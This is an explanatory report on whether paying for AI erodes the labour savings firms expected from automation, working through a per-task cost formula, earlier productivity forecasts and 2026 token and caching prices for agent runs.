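# AI costs and labour savings: what companies pay for AI and whether it erodes the gains expected from automation

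## How a firm compares the cost of AI with the cost of labour

Labour substitution is the use of AI to do work that a firm would otherwise pay people for. A firm can substitute by laying off workers, leaving posts unfilled or hiring fewer contractors. Forecasts made in 2023 and 2024 predicted large savings from substitution. Firms have since found out what AI costs them in practice, and how much of the expected saving remains depends on what they spend on models, failed attempts, people to check the results, and setup.

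The comparison between AI and labour costs seemed to change during 2026. In spring, technology executives praised employees for using as much AI as possible, but by summer this fad had met a backlash, according to *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026). Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* reported that some companies were spending more on AI than on salaries. By October, the average price that businesses paid OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest suppliers, was 48% below its February peak, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). Firms kept using more AI, but their spending on it rose only 1.65% in October, based on payment records from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

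To find out whether AI is cheaper than a worker, a firm has to calculate what the same piece of work costs with each. The spring bills and the autumn price cuts are not enough to determine this.

### Tokens, agents and wages

A token is a small piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word, and suppliers use it to meter what their models read and write. The title of Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) suggests a comparison with electricity. The comparison is a good one because tokens and kilowatt-hours both measure how much a customer uses, not what the customer gets done with it.

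Firms buy AI through subscriptions or metered billing. A subscription charges a fixed fee per user, typically with a usage cap that rises with the price of the plan. Metered billing charges for every token, so the firm's bill depends on how much its employees and their software use the AI that month. To compare either with a wage, the firm needs the charge for one attempt at a task, which this section calls the model bill. Under metered billing, the model bill is the token price times the number of tokens used. Under a subscription, it is the monthly fee divided by the number of tasks attempted that month. If a worker uses a $20 monthly subscription for forty tasks, each one costs 50 cents.

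The number of tokens can be hard to predict, especially with agents, which are AI systems that work through many steps of a task by themselves, using tools and re-reading their own results. Bellio (2026), in *The price of AI is not the cost of AI*, an article for IBM, describes a developer who asks a coding assistant to fix a bug. The assistant scans the code, checks the documentation, writes a patch and runs a test. If the test fails, it retrieves more material and tries again. The firm pays for every step, even though the developer made only one request. Its bill can therefore rise while tokens get cheaper. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025.

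The cost of labour in this comparison is the loaded wage, which is the employer's full hourly cost for a worker, including benefits, payroll taxes and overheads. It is well above the hourly pay shown on a payslip. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), private employers in the United States paid an average of $46.89 per hour worked in June 2026, 30% of it in benefits, and $54.00 for full-time workers. These figures exclude overheads such as office space and equipment.

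### The saving on one task

Suppose a task takes a person h hours at a loaded wage of w, so that doing it by hand costs h·w. If the firm uses AI instead, it pays a model bill of m for one attempt, and a person spends r hours checking the result. A share s of attempts, the success rate, is good enough to use. A person redoes the rest from scratch, which adds (1 − s)·h·w to the average task. The firm has also spent a one-off sum F on integration, data, training and redesigned work, and it spreads that over N tasks. With AI, then, the average task costs

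m + r·w + (1 − s)·h·w + F/N

and subtracting this from h·w leaves

**Saving per task = s·h·w − m − r·w − F/N**

In a hypothetical example, a task takes a person two hours at $60 an hour, or $120. The AI succeeds in 70% of attempts, each attempt costs $5, a check takes 0.4 hours (24 minutes), and set-up costs $8 per task. The firm saves an average of $47 per task. The table shows the effect of changing one term at a time.

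| Case | Labour avoided (s·h·w) | Model bill (m) | Review (r·w) | Set-up (F/N) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | $84 | $5 | $24 | $8 | $47 |
| Model bill five times higher | $84 | $25 | $24 | $8 | $27 |
| Success rate of 50% | $60 | $5 | $24 | $8 | $23 |
| One hour of review | $84 | $5 | $60 | $8 | $11 |

In the base example, the task costs $73 with AI, of which $60 is wages: $24 for checking and $36 for redoing failures. The model bill is the smallest item. If tokens were free, the saving would rise only from $47 to $52.

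The terms also change together, so the token price is a poor guide to which model to buy. A model that costs $25 per attempt instead of $5 pays for itself if it raises the success rate by 17 percentage points, or if its clearer output takes twenty minutes off the check. Bellio notes that the savings from a small, cheap model disappear if its work needs extra corrections, and that a cap on tokens can stop an assistant just before it reaches a usable fix.

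If the other terms stay fixed, a task that takes a person less than about 53 minutes is not worth handing to AI, because the check and the set-up cost the same however little labour the AI saves. The set-up cost of $8 per task assumes that the firm spreads $80,000 over 10,000 tasks. If only 1,000 tasks arrive, set-up costs $80 per task and the saving becomes a loss of $25 per task.

With the wage terms grouped, the saving equals w·(s·h − r) − m − F/N. AI can therefore save money only if the hours of work it avoids (s·h) exceed the hours people spend checking it (r). If they don't, AI saves no money even when tokens are free.

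*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, makes this comparison without set-up costs, for models that are now more than a year old. AI models and experienced professionals produced the same pieces of work, such as reports and spreadsheets, and other experts compared the results blind. Across 220 tasks, the professionals took an average of 404 minutes, worth $361, while reviewing a model's output took 109 minutes, worth $86. A GPT-5 attempt was 474 times cheaper than the professional's work, which implies a cost of about 76 cents. But experts preferred GPT-5's output only 39% of the time. Including the cost of a person checking every output and redoing the inadequate ones, using GPT-5 was only 1.18 times cheaper, a saving of roughly $54 per task.

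GPT-4o, an older model, cost even less, at about 7 cents an attempt. But it won 12.5% of comparisons, so it saved about $45 of labour, while checking its output cost $86. Using it made the work about 11% more expensive than doing it by hand.

These figures are biased against AI in one respect, because they count an output as a success only if it beat the expert's, and many of the losing outputs were usable. Better models have since raised the success rate, but they do not by themselves shorten the review. Lijo (2026) calculated in *Counting the Bandages* that if people check every output at the pace Patwardhan and colleagues recorded, GPT-5 could make the work at most 3.6 times faster, even if every draft were perfect.

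AI looks much cheaper when a comparison leaves out the cost of human review. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), for example, reports that human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while two agents cost $0.94 and $2.39. These figures exclude the cost of checking the agents' work, though the paper notes that people may still need to verify it.

### What the sum leaves out

The formula assumes that the check catches every failure. Lijo mainly argues that time saved means little until one also counts the errors that get through, since the quickest way to save time is not to check. A firm can account for this by working out how much an undetected error would have to cost to cancel the saving. If using AI in the base example let through three more errors per hundred tasks than working by hand, an average cost of about $1,570 to correct each one would cancel the $47 saving. A wrong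 figure in a contract could easily cost more than that, though a typo in a slide would not.

Workers partly choose how much time they spend reviewing AI output. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides how much to delegate to AI and how carefully to check its work, and who bears the costs of execution, verification and correction. When the AI is less reliable than the worker, delegating without checking can lower the chance that the task succeeds. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying it as separate, and includes in the verification cost the time an error can go undetected. For example, an investor who backs a company on an AI's advice may read the analysis in an hour but not learn for years whether it was right.

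People also spend time on a task before there is anything to check. Fortune (2026), in a September report on OpenAI's research agents, said that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. A firm should count that time in r, though it will probably have to estimate it, because invoices cover only m. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a study of agents running on a small device in an engineering setting, found that electricity was the smallest cost and labour the largest, "which no meter records". Before they had a first comparable result for each new type of task, people had to write and calibrate a checking script, keep each run's answers out of the others, and make the records good enough to audit.

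### Hours saved and money saved

The $47 saving per task is partly notional. In the base example, AI cuts the human time per task from two hours to one, of which 0.4 hours is spent checking and an average of 0.6 hours redoing failures. The firm gains $60 worth of time and pays $13 for the model and the set-up. If it then needs fewer paid hours, AI has substituted for labour and the $47 appears in its accounts. If the same staff use the hour to do more work, AI has helped them without replacing anyone, and the gain depends on the value of the extra work. If the hour is wasted, payroll is unchanged and the firm is $13 per task worse off.

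Much of the best evidence on AI at work concerns increases in workers' output. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which AI raised output by 50% in marketing, 26% in software development and 14% to 15% in customer support. A firm whose developers produce 26% more saves on wages only if it employs fewer developers than it otherwise would, and it may prefer not to if it has much more software it wants built.

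### Three claims that headlines merge

"AI costs more than people" can mean that a firm's total AI bill is higher than it forecast, higher than the cost of the labour the AI replaces, or higher than its entire payroll. Axios ran a story with a headline about AI costing more than human workers, but none of its three examples compared AI with a person doing the same task. Uber had used up its AI budget for 2026, a team at Nvidia spent far more on computing than on its employees, and the head of a start-up, Swan AI, was proud of the size of his AI bill.

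The three claims are independent, as a few invented firms show. The first firm budgets $5,000 for 1,000 tasks like the base example, but its employees find the AI useful and send it 10,000. The bill is $50,000, ten times the forecast, yet each task still saves at least $47, and the firm spends twelve times as much on wages for checking and redoing the work as it does on the AI. Real firms could easily have overrun their budgets too. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* found that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens grew thirteenfold between January 2025 and January 2026, so a budget based on the previous year's bills would have been far too small.

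Suppose a firm correctly forecasts a model bill of $5 per attempt, but only a quarter of the attempts succeed. The firm loses $7 on every task, so the AI costs more than the labour it replaces, even though the bill is on budget and small compared with the payroll. In GDPval, using GPT-4o also cost more than labour, although the model bill was only a few cents.

In a final example, a firm has three employees who together work 450 hours a month and cost $27,000. Their AI agents attempt 5,000 two-hour tasks at $10 each and succeed in 98% of them. Checking takes the employees three minutes per task, or 250 hours, and redoing the 100 failures takes another 200. The AI bill is $50,000, as planned and nearly twice the payroll. Doing the work by hand would have cost $600,000. The bill exceeds the payroll because the AI has replaced so much labour. A large bill can also have little to do with replacing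 labour, as is probably true of much of the computing that Nvidia's team uses to develop AI.

Of the three comparisons, only the one with the labour replaced shows whether automation saves money. AI bills larger than payroll are rare in any case. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* found that even the 1% of firms with the highest AI spending per employee spent less than half an engineer's typical salary on each employee. Kharazian's October figure for that group is more than a third higher, but still below the salary. More than half of the executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026) expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in 2026, which would pay the average private-sector worker for a little over four hours.

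## What the early forecasts assumed about costs and savings

In 2023 little data existed on what firms paid for AI, so forecasters worked from job descriptions. They estimated exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that AI could technically do or speed up, regardless of cost. Some then converted exposure into jobs, dollars or economic growth. The savings they predicted depended heavily on whether they counted the cost of the AI, and at which step.

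### Scoring exposure

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the exposure scores that many later forecasts used. They took 19,265 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and asked whether a large language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task without lowering the quality of the work. Human annotators and GPT-4 rated the tasks separately. A task counted as directly exposed if a chat window was enough, and as exposed with extra software if someone would first have to build a tool on top of the model.

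An occupation with twenty tasks might have three that are directly exposed and six that are exposed only with extra software. Its exposure is 15% if only the three count, 30% if the six get half weight, and 45% if all nine count fully. These figures are close to the averages that the human annotators found across occupations. Eloundou and colleagues mostly used the half-weight version.

The half weight is meant to allow for the investment that the extra software would need. It is the only allowance for cost in the scores, and it is the same whether a tool takes an afternoon or a year to build. By the human ratings, 3% of US workers have more than half their tasks exposed if the extra software doesn't count, compared with about 19% at half weight and up to 49% at full weight.

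Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast adoption or separate tasks that AI would take over from tasks it would help with. They estimated one part of the saving formula, AI's effect on hours of work, but not the wage, the model bill or the set-up cost. They guessed that actual time savings would be smaller than their ratings implied, and acknowledged that their annotators knew the models better than they knew the occupations.

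### From exposure to jobs and dollars

Goldman Sachs economists Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) went further and used exposure to AI to estimate its effects on jobs. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, they judged that AI could do 13 of the 39 types of work activity in O*NET, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is level 4, while analysing the cost of medical care at all US hospitals is level 6. They assumed that AI could not automate jobs done largely outdoors or by physical labour.

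On these assumptions, AI could do a quarter of current work in the United States, with the share ranging from 46% in office administration to 1% in building and grounds cleaning and maintenance. The worldwide share was 18%, equivalent to 300 million full-time jobs. This widely quoted number adds up parts of jobs, so it does not mean that 300 million people would be out of work. To illustrate how many workers AI might replace, Hatzius and colleagues assumed that people would lose their jobs if AI could do at least 50% of their work, and would keep their jobs and get more done if it could do 10% to 49%. On that basis, AI would replace 7% of US workers and help 63%.

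To estimate the effect on economic growth, they assumed that most displaced workers would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive. They also assumed that workers who kept partly exposed jobs would become more productive at the rate found in earlier studies of firms that adopted AI, typically 2 to 3 percentage points a year. If these changes took place over ten years, starting when about half of businesses had adopted generative AI, US labour productivity (output per hour worked) would grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster, which adds up to roughly 16% over the decade.

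This calculation does not include a price for AI. Hatzius and colleagues varied the difficulty of the tasks AI could do, which moved the result between 0.3 and 2.9 percentage points a year. They also varied the speed of adoption, and spreading the gains over thirty years instead of ten cut the yearly boost by two thirds. High costs might be one reason for slow adoption, but in this calculation a firm that adopts late still gets the full saving.

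Goldman Sachs economists later wrote in *AI investment forecast to approach $200 billion globally by 2025* that businesses would need to spend significant sums upfront on technology, skills and reshaping how they work. The bank's *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* gives a more gradual timetable, with AI adding 0.4 percentage points to US growth by 2034.

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) valued 63 business uses of the technology, such as writing personalised marketing emails, at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. It also examined more than 2,100 work activities in some 850 occupations. Adding the productivity gains from these, and removing the overlap, brought the total to between $6.1 trillion and $7.9 trillion a year. Both totals are estimates of benefits, with no matching estimate of what the AI would cost.

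McKinsey used costs to estimate when automation would happen. Its analysts thought that existing technology could in principle automate activities that take up 60% to 70% of employees' time. But someone would first have to build a working product, it would have to cost less than the people it replaced, and its use would take time to spread. Allowing for these delays, they expected automation to reach half of 2023's work activities between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. They expected it later in countries such as India and Mexico, where AI has to compete with lower wages.

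By this reckoning, generative AI alone would add 0.1% to 0.6% a year to labour productivity through 2040. That is well below Goldman's 1.5 points, even though McKinsey started from a much higher technical potential. (McKinsey's 60% to 70% includes other technologies, which explains part of the contrast.)

### What it costs to build a system

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) calculated whether automation would save firms money. They studied computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, because researchers had better cost data for it than for language models. They identified 420 tasks in O*NET that a vision system might do, such as checking that trays contain the required items, and surveyed people familiar with each task about how accurate the work has to be. For each task and firm size, they compared the five-year cost of labour with that of a system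 that did the work equally well, and assumed that a firm would automate only if the system was cheaper.

The firm pays engineers $1.765 million to build and install the system, and $242,840 a year to maintain it. It also pays for training data and for retraining the system every year as conditions change. These costs rise steeply with the accuracy required. Running the finished system costs very little, at most 40 cents of computing for each hour of human work it replaces.

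Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their effort checking ingredients. A camera system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year. Over five years, at the model's discount rate of 5%, those savings are worth about $65,000, while engineering and maintenance alone cost $2.9 million. The firm would need about 220 bakers for the salary savings to cover that cost, even without counting data and computing.

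In the formula for the saving per task, nearly all of this cost is in F, the set-up cost. The saving therefore depends on N, the number of tasks that share F, which is why firm size matters so much. The median US employee works at a firm with 500 to 749 employees, where almost no vision work was worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

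Svanberg and colleagues estimated that 23% of the wages US businesses outside farming paid for vision tasks were worth automating at 2023 costs. Those tasks account for only 1.6% of all pay, so the part worth automating was about 0.4% of the total. When the researchers changed one cost assumption at a time, the share of vision wages worth automating never rose above 33%. It reached 49% when they assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team together. If a single system could do each task for every firm in the country, the share would be 88%.

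Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* similarly reports that automation is technically feasible for 80% of vision tasks but also cost-effective for 23%. Most of the gap comes from the cost of adapting a general system to one firm's work.

The estimate has some weak points. About 40% of the vision tasks need an accuracy above 95%, higher than any in the data behind the cost model, so Svanberg and colleagues had to extrapolate. Some of the people they surveyed probably had only a vague idea of what error rate would be acceptable. The model also covers only systems that fully replace the worker on a task, not those that help the worker do it.

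### From savings on tasks to national productivity

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied the 23% to AI in general. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is output relative to all inputs together, so it does not rise merely because firms buy more computers. Acemoglu relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, by which a cost saving raises national productivity in proportion to the share of the economy it affects. If AI makes 1% of the economy's work 10% cheaper, for example, productivity rises by 0.1%. This gives

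**Productivity gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × average cost saving**

Acemoglu took the main inputs from other researchers:

1. About 19.9% of work is exposed to AI, according to the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.
2. Firms will find 23% of that work worth automating within ten years, which is the share Svanberg and colleagues calculated for vision. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all work.
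3. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of a task. This is the average of 40%, from an experiment in which professionals wrote documents with ChatGPT, and 14%, from a study of customer-support staff.
4. Labour is only part of the cost of production, a little over half in these tasks, so the overall cost falls by 14.4%.
5. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

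Acemoglu thought even this estimate was probably too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success, and he expected smaller savings on harder ones. Allowing for this lowered his estimate of the gain to less than 0.53%.

Since the terms are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the result. The table holds exposure at 19.9% and varies the other inputs, using the savings found in each of the two experiments and alternative estimates from Svanberg and colleagues.

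| Case | Share worth automating | Labour-cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Lower saving | 23% | 14% | 0.34% |
| Higher saving | 23% | 40% | 0.98% |
| Minimal building costs | 49% | 27% | 1.4% |
| One shared system per task | 88% | 27% | 2.5% |
| Shared system and higher saving | 88% | 40% | 3.7% |

Even the figure in the last row is far below the 16% implied by Goldman's forecast. Yet the two forecasts started from similar shares of work exposed to AI, a quarter for Goldman's economists and a fifth for Acemoglu. The comparison is loose because investment can raise labour productivity without raising total factor productivity. Cost explains only part of the gap, since Acemoglu's gain would be only 2.9% even if every exposed task were worth automating. Much of the rest comes from the large yearly gains that Goldman's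 economists assumed for workers who keep their jobs. Their forecast was still 1.2 points a year when they assumed that AI displaced nobody.

Acemoglu counts the price of AI when he calculates which tasks firms automate, but not when he calculates how much they save. The 27% comes from studies of how quickly people worked with AI, so it accounts for the time they spent correcting the AI's output but not for the model bill or the set-up cost. In GDPval, the OpenAI study described earlier, using GPT-5 saved about 15% of the cost of a professional's work after the researchers counted the model bill, checking and rework, which is close to the lower saving in the table.

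The share of work exposed to AI is also uncertain. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework with newer inputs, and classes 42% of jobs as exposed because AI could automate at least half of their activities. Acemoglu's 19.9% is a share of tasks, not jobs, but as a rough guide, replacing it with 42% would raise his estimated gain to 1.4%.

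### When partial automation is cheaper

Firms can also use AI for part of a task and leave the rest to people. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, extended the vision model in March 2026 to include this option. Several of them had also worked on the earlier paper. In their model, a firm chooses how accurate a system to pay for, and people do whatever work remains. In simplified notation,

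**Cost with AI = (1 − v·q) × labour cost without AI + cost of the AI system**

where v is the share of the task that AI could do in principle, and q is the share of that part's labour that the chosen system saves.

Suppose people do a task for $100,000 a year, and 60% of the work is visual. A system that costs $10,000 a year and saves half of the visual work reduces the total cost to $80,000. One that costs $25,000 and saves 90% of it reduces the total to $71,000. A perfect system that costs $50,000 reduces the total only to $90,000. The firm does best with the $25,000 system, although fully automating the visual work would also be cheaper than using people alone.

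Li and colleagues trained vision models of different sizes, with different amounts of data and numbers of training steps, to find out how fast costs rise with accuracy. Each further gain in accuracy cost more than the last. They used entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to estimate the labour saved, because psychologists have found that people take longer to choose when there are more possibilities. If a system narrows eight equally likely diagnoses to two, for example, uncertainty falls from three bits to one, and they assumed that the doctor's time on that decision falls by two thirds. They took the required accuracy from a survey of 3,778 people familiar with the tasks, and used GPT-4o to break each task into smaller decisions.

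A later paper found that the vision tasks worth automating for an individual firm accounted for about 11% of the wages paid for all such tasks, and that most of the labour saved came from partial automation. Extensive automation suited simple tasks with few parts, but a more limited use of AI was better for complex ones. As in the earlier paper, the share worth automating rose sharply when many firms could use the same system.

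The share is lower than Svanberg and colleagues' 23%. An extra option cannot by itself make automation less attractive, so the drop must come from other changes to the model. One is probably that Li and colleagues allowed AI to save labour only on the visual part of each task.

Li and colleagues argue that their findings extend to language models, which also need ever more data and computing for each gain in accuracy. This seems reasonable for a firm that trains a model for its own purposes. But a firm that rents a general model pays for the model's development only through token prices or a subscription, and it has no training to pay for if the model is good enough as it is. They recognise that this is true of some tasks, but they measured costs and savings only for vision.

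The method for estimating the labour saved is also harder to apply to language, because a legal memo or a piece of software is not a choice from a list, as a diagnosis can be. The model has no separate cost for checking the AI's work, although in GDPval checking cost far more than the AI itself. It also holds wages, AI prices and the set of tasks fixed, and leaves out any benefit from better work or new products.

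### Did the cost-based forecasts freeze the price of AI?

Critics often object that the cost-based forecasts assumed AI would stay as it was in 2023. This is a fairer criticism of Acemoglu than of Svanberg and colleagues, because Acemoglu used a share calculated at 2023 costs for the following ten years. Since 2023, the price of a token has fallen by more than 90%, and models have improved quickly.

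Svanberg and colleagues simulated how falling costs would affect automation. If the cost of a whole system halved every year, half of vision work would be worth automating by 2026, and using that share in Acemoglu's estimate would give a gain of 1.4%. If costs fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. Token prices have fallen about as fast as system costs do in the first scenario, but tokens are only part of what a firm pays for. In the vision model, the price of computing had little effect on the results, and engineering and data costs had much more. Svanberg and colleagues point out that the costs that fall fastest become the least important to the pace of automation.

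Svanberg and colleagues were too cautious about how quickly firms would share AI systems. They expected suppliers to struggle to sell the same vision system to many firms, because each sale takes effort and firms often keep the necessary data to themselves. General language models avoid some of these problems, since one model can do many kinds of work for many customers. Svanberg and colleagues noted that language models carry over to new settings better than vision models do, but expected firms to need further training for specialised knowledge. Their estimate of 23% is probably too low for tasks that a general model can do without that training. It is more plausible for work that depends on a firm's own records and software.

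*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mainly objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels, such as faster research. The essay argues that productivity growth could double if more fields of research came to rely on heavy computing. That may be a good reason to expect more growth than Acemoglu does, but it has little bearing on whether a firm saves money by giving AI a particular task, because much of the benefit of faster research goes to other firms and to customers.

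Defenders of the cost-based approach can reply that the exposure-based forecasts left out the price of AI rather than misjudging it. Goldman's estimate that AI could do a quarter of US work would be the same whether each attempt at a task cost one cent or a thousand dollars. McKinsey's adoption dates are an exception, since they depend on how the cost of AI compares with wages.

The forecasters who considered costs therefore asked the more useful question, but the main cost has changed. In 2023 it was the engineering needed for a custom vision system, whereas with a rented language model it is often the time people spend checking and redoing the work.

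| Forecast | Cost assumption | What has since been observed |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | No prices; half weight for tasks that need extra software | In GDPval, GPT-5 attempts cost very little, but checking and rework reduced the total saving to about 15% |
| Hatzius and colleagues, 2023 | No price for AI; slower adoption delays the gains | More than half of executives in an Atlanta Fed survey expected to spend $200 or less per employee on AI in 2026, which suggests that many firms still use it lightly |
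| McKinsey, 2023 | AI must cost less than wages before firms adopt it; no AI bill set against the dollar totals | Token prices have fallen by more than 90% since 2023, but firms still pay people to check the results |
| Svanberg and colleagues, 2024 | $1.765 million to build a custom vision system, plus data and upkeep | Firms can rent general language models by subscription or by the token, so many customers share the cost of development |
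| Acemoglu, 2024 | 23% of exposed work worth automating over ten years; 27% saving before paying for AI | Studies in Stanford's 2026 AI Index found output gains of 14% to 50%, equivalent to labour savings of about 12% to 33% |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Costs rise steeply with accuracy; people do the remaining work | More than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks by OpenAI's research agents needed human intervention |

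## Token prices, tokens per task and whether the prices will last

The average price that businesses paid for a token roughly halved between March and October 2026. The model bill depends just as much on the number of tokens per task, which varies far more than the price did. In the example below, an agent that fixes a bug uses more than 600 times as many tokens as a model that answers one question about it.

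### How the bill adds up

Suppliers charge one price for the text a model reads (input tokens) and a higher one for the text it writes (output tokens). They charge a third, much lower price for input that the model has read recently, because they can keep the processed text in a temporary store, or cache, and skip most of the work the next time. OpenAI calculates a customer's charge by applying the right rate to each category of tokens and adding up the results. For an agent, the sum runs over all its steps:

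**Model bill (m) = sum over all steps of (new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price)**

Output tokens usually cost five times as much as input tokens. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) attributes the difference to models writing one token at a time, with each token tying up scarce, expensive memory, whereas reading input is cheap.

Anthropic also charges for storing text in the cache, at 1.25 times the input price for five minutes and 2 times for an hour. Reading the text back usually costs 10% of the input price, so sending the same text twice within five minutes costs 1.35 times the input price in total instead of 2 times. Reading back costs less on two of Anthropic's strongest models, at 5% of the input price on Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.1.

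### One bug fix, priced two ways

Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 6,000-token prompt asking it to fix faulty code and a 1,500-token answer would cost a developer 5.4 cents in total.

The developer could instead give the bug to an agent that runs on the same model. The agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 60 steps. At each step it writes 500 tokens, such as a command or an edit, and gets back 1,500 tokens, such as a file or a test result. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the software resends the whole record at each step. By the last step the record is 138,000 tokens long, and the model has re-read each token an average of 33 times.

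| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single answer** | | | |
| Input | 6,000 | $4.00 | $0.024 |
| Output | 1,500 | $20.00 | $0.030 |
| Total | 7,500 | $7.20 on average | $0.054 |
| **Agent run** | | | |
| New input, stored in the cache | 138,000 | $5.00 | $0.69 |
| Cached input, read again | 4,602,000 | $0.20 | $0.92 |
| Output | 30,000 | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Total | 4,770,000 | $0.46 on average | $2.21 |

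The agent run costs 41 times as much as the single answer, but its average price per token is 94% lower. A firm that moved its developers from the chat window to the agent would pay much more in total but much less per token, even if the supplier changed no prices.

Without a cache, the agent run would cost $19.56. Even with a cache, the cost grows faster than the number of steps, because the agent re-reads a longer record at each step. A run of 120 steps instead of 60 would cost $5.77, or 2.6 times as much.

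Small details of how the agent runs can also change the bill. If it waits more than five minutes for a test, the cache may expire, and storing a record of 100,000 tokens again costs 50 cents, compared with 2 cents to read it from the cache. On OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the input and cache rates double once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, which the agent in the example would reach at step 128. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and suppliers bill this as output. If Opus 5.5 wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its single answer, the cost would rise from 5 cents to 25.

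The next table shows what the same two jobs would cost on other models, based on list prices for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The calculation uses the same number of tokens and steps for every model, although a weaker model may need more.

| Model | Input, cached and output price per million | Single answer | Agent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10, $1, $50 | 13.5 cents | $7.83 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10, $0.25, $50 | 13.5 cents | $4.38 |
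| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4, $0.20, $20 | 5.4 cents | $2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2, $0.20, $10 | 2.7 cents | $1.57 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2, $0.20, $10 | 2.7 cents | $1.57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10, $0.01, $0.50 | 0.1 cents | $0.08 |

Headline prices are a poor guide to what agents cost. Astra and Fable 5.1 have the same input and output prices, but the agent run costs 79% more on Astra because its cached input is four times as expensive. Opus costs twice as much as Sonnet for a single answer but only 41% more for the agent run.

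All of these runs cost little compared with a worker's time. A full-time private-sector worker costs an average of $54 an hour, so the run on Opus costs as much as two and a half minutes of work, and the run on Astra costs as much as nine minutes. For the two-hour task in the first section's base example, Astra would justify its price if it succeeded just six or seven percentage points more often than Luna.

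### The price record for 2026

The effective token price is the average price firms pay per million tokens, taking into account discounts, cheaper cached input and their choice of model. For businesses buying from OpenAI and Anthropic, it peaked at $1.15 in March 2026 and was $0.68 in early September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Ramp put it at $0.56 in the week ending 23 October. Roytburg (2026) gave separate early September figures for the two suppliers in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*.

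| Date in 2026 | Both suppliers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $1.15 | – | – |
| Early September | $0.68 | $0.48 | $0.90 |
| Week ending 25 September | $0.76 | $0.80 | $0.73 |
| Week ending 23 October | $0.56 | $0.46 | $0.61 |

The price fell overall but rose during September because OpenAI's average jumped from 48 to 80 cents. The most likely reason is a shift to an expensive new model, since Roytburg describes similar jumps when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol. Those jumps also faded.

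The peak is also uncertain. In October, Phillips gave Ramp's peak as $1.22 in late February, perhaps because Ramp had revised the series. The fall to $0.56 is 54% from that peak and 51% from the lower one. Ramp's figures come from businesses that use its software for managing token spending, and it warns that they do not represent all AI spending on its platform.

Silicon Data, which tracks computing prices, has a separate index that averages prices across a wider range of models, weighted by customer use. Phillips reports that this index peaked at $2.07 in late May and had fallen 54%, to below $1, by late October. The two indexes cover different customers and models, so their levels are hard to compare, but it is reassuring that they fell by about the same proportion.

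### Why the average can fall without a price cut

Caching probably affects these averages more than anything else. Anthropic's customers on Ramp paid 61 cents per million tokens in late October, less than a third of the input price for Sonnet 5.5. They could hardly have paid so little unless most of their tokens were cached. In the agent run above, 96% of tokens are cached. Chris Clark of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, told Phillips that longer agent sessions were helping to push prices down because of caching.

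Suppliers have also cut the price of cached input. In June, *Claude Fable 5 Pricing*, a guide from the software company Emergent, listed it at $1 per million tokens on Fable 5 and $0.50 on Opus 4.8. On Fable 5.1 it costs $0.25. Fable's input and output prices have not changed, but the agent run that costs $4.38 on Fable 5.1 would have cost $7.83 on Fable 5, a fall of 44%. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, input and output prices fell by 20%, while the cost of the agent run fell by about 44%, from $3.91 to $2.21.

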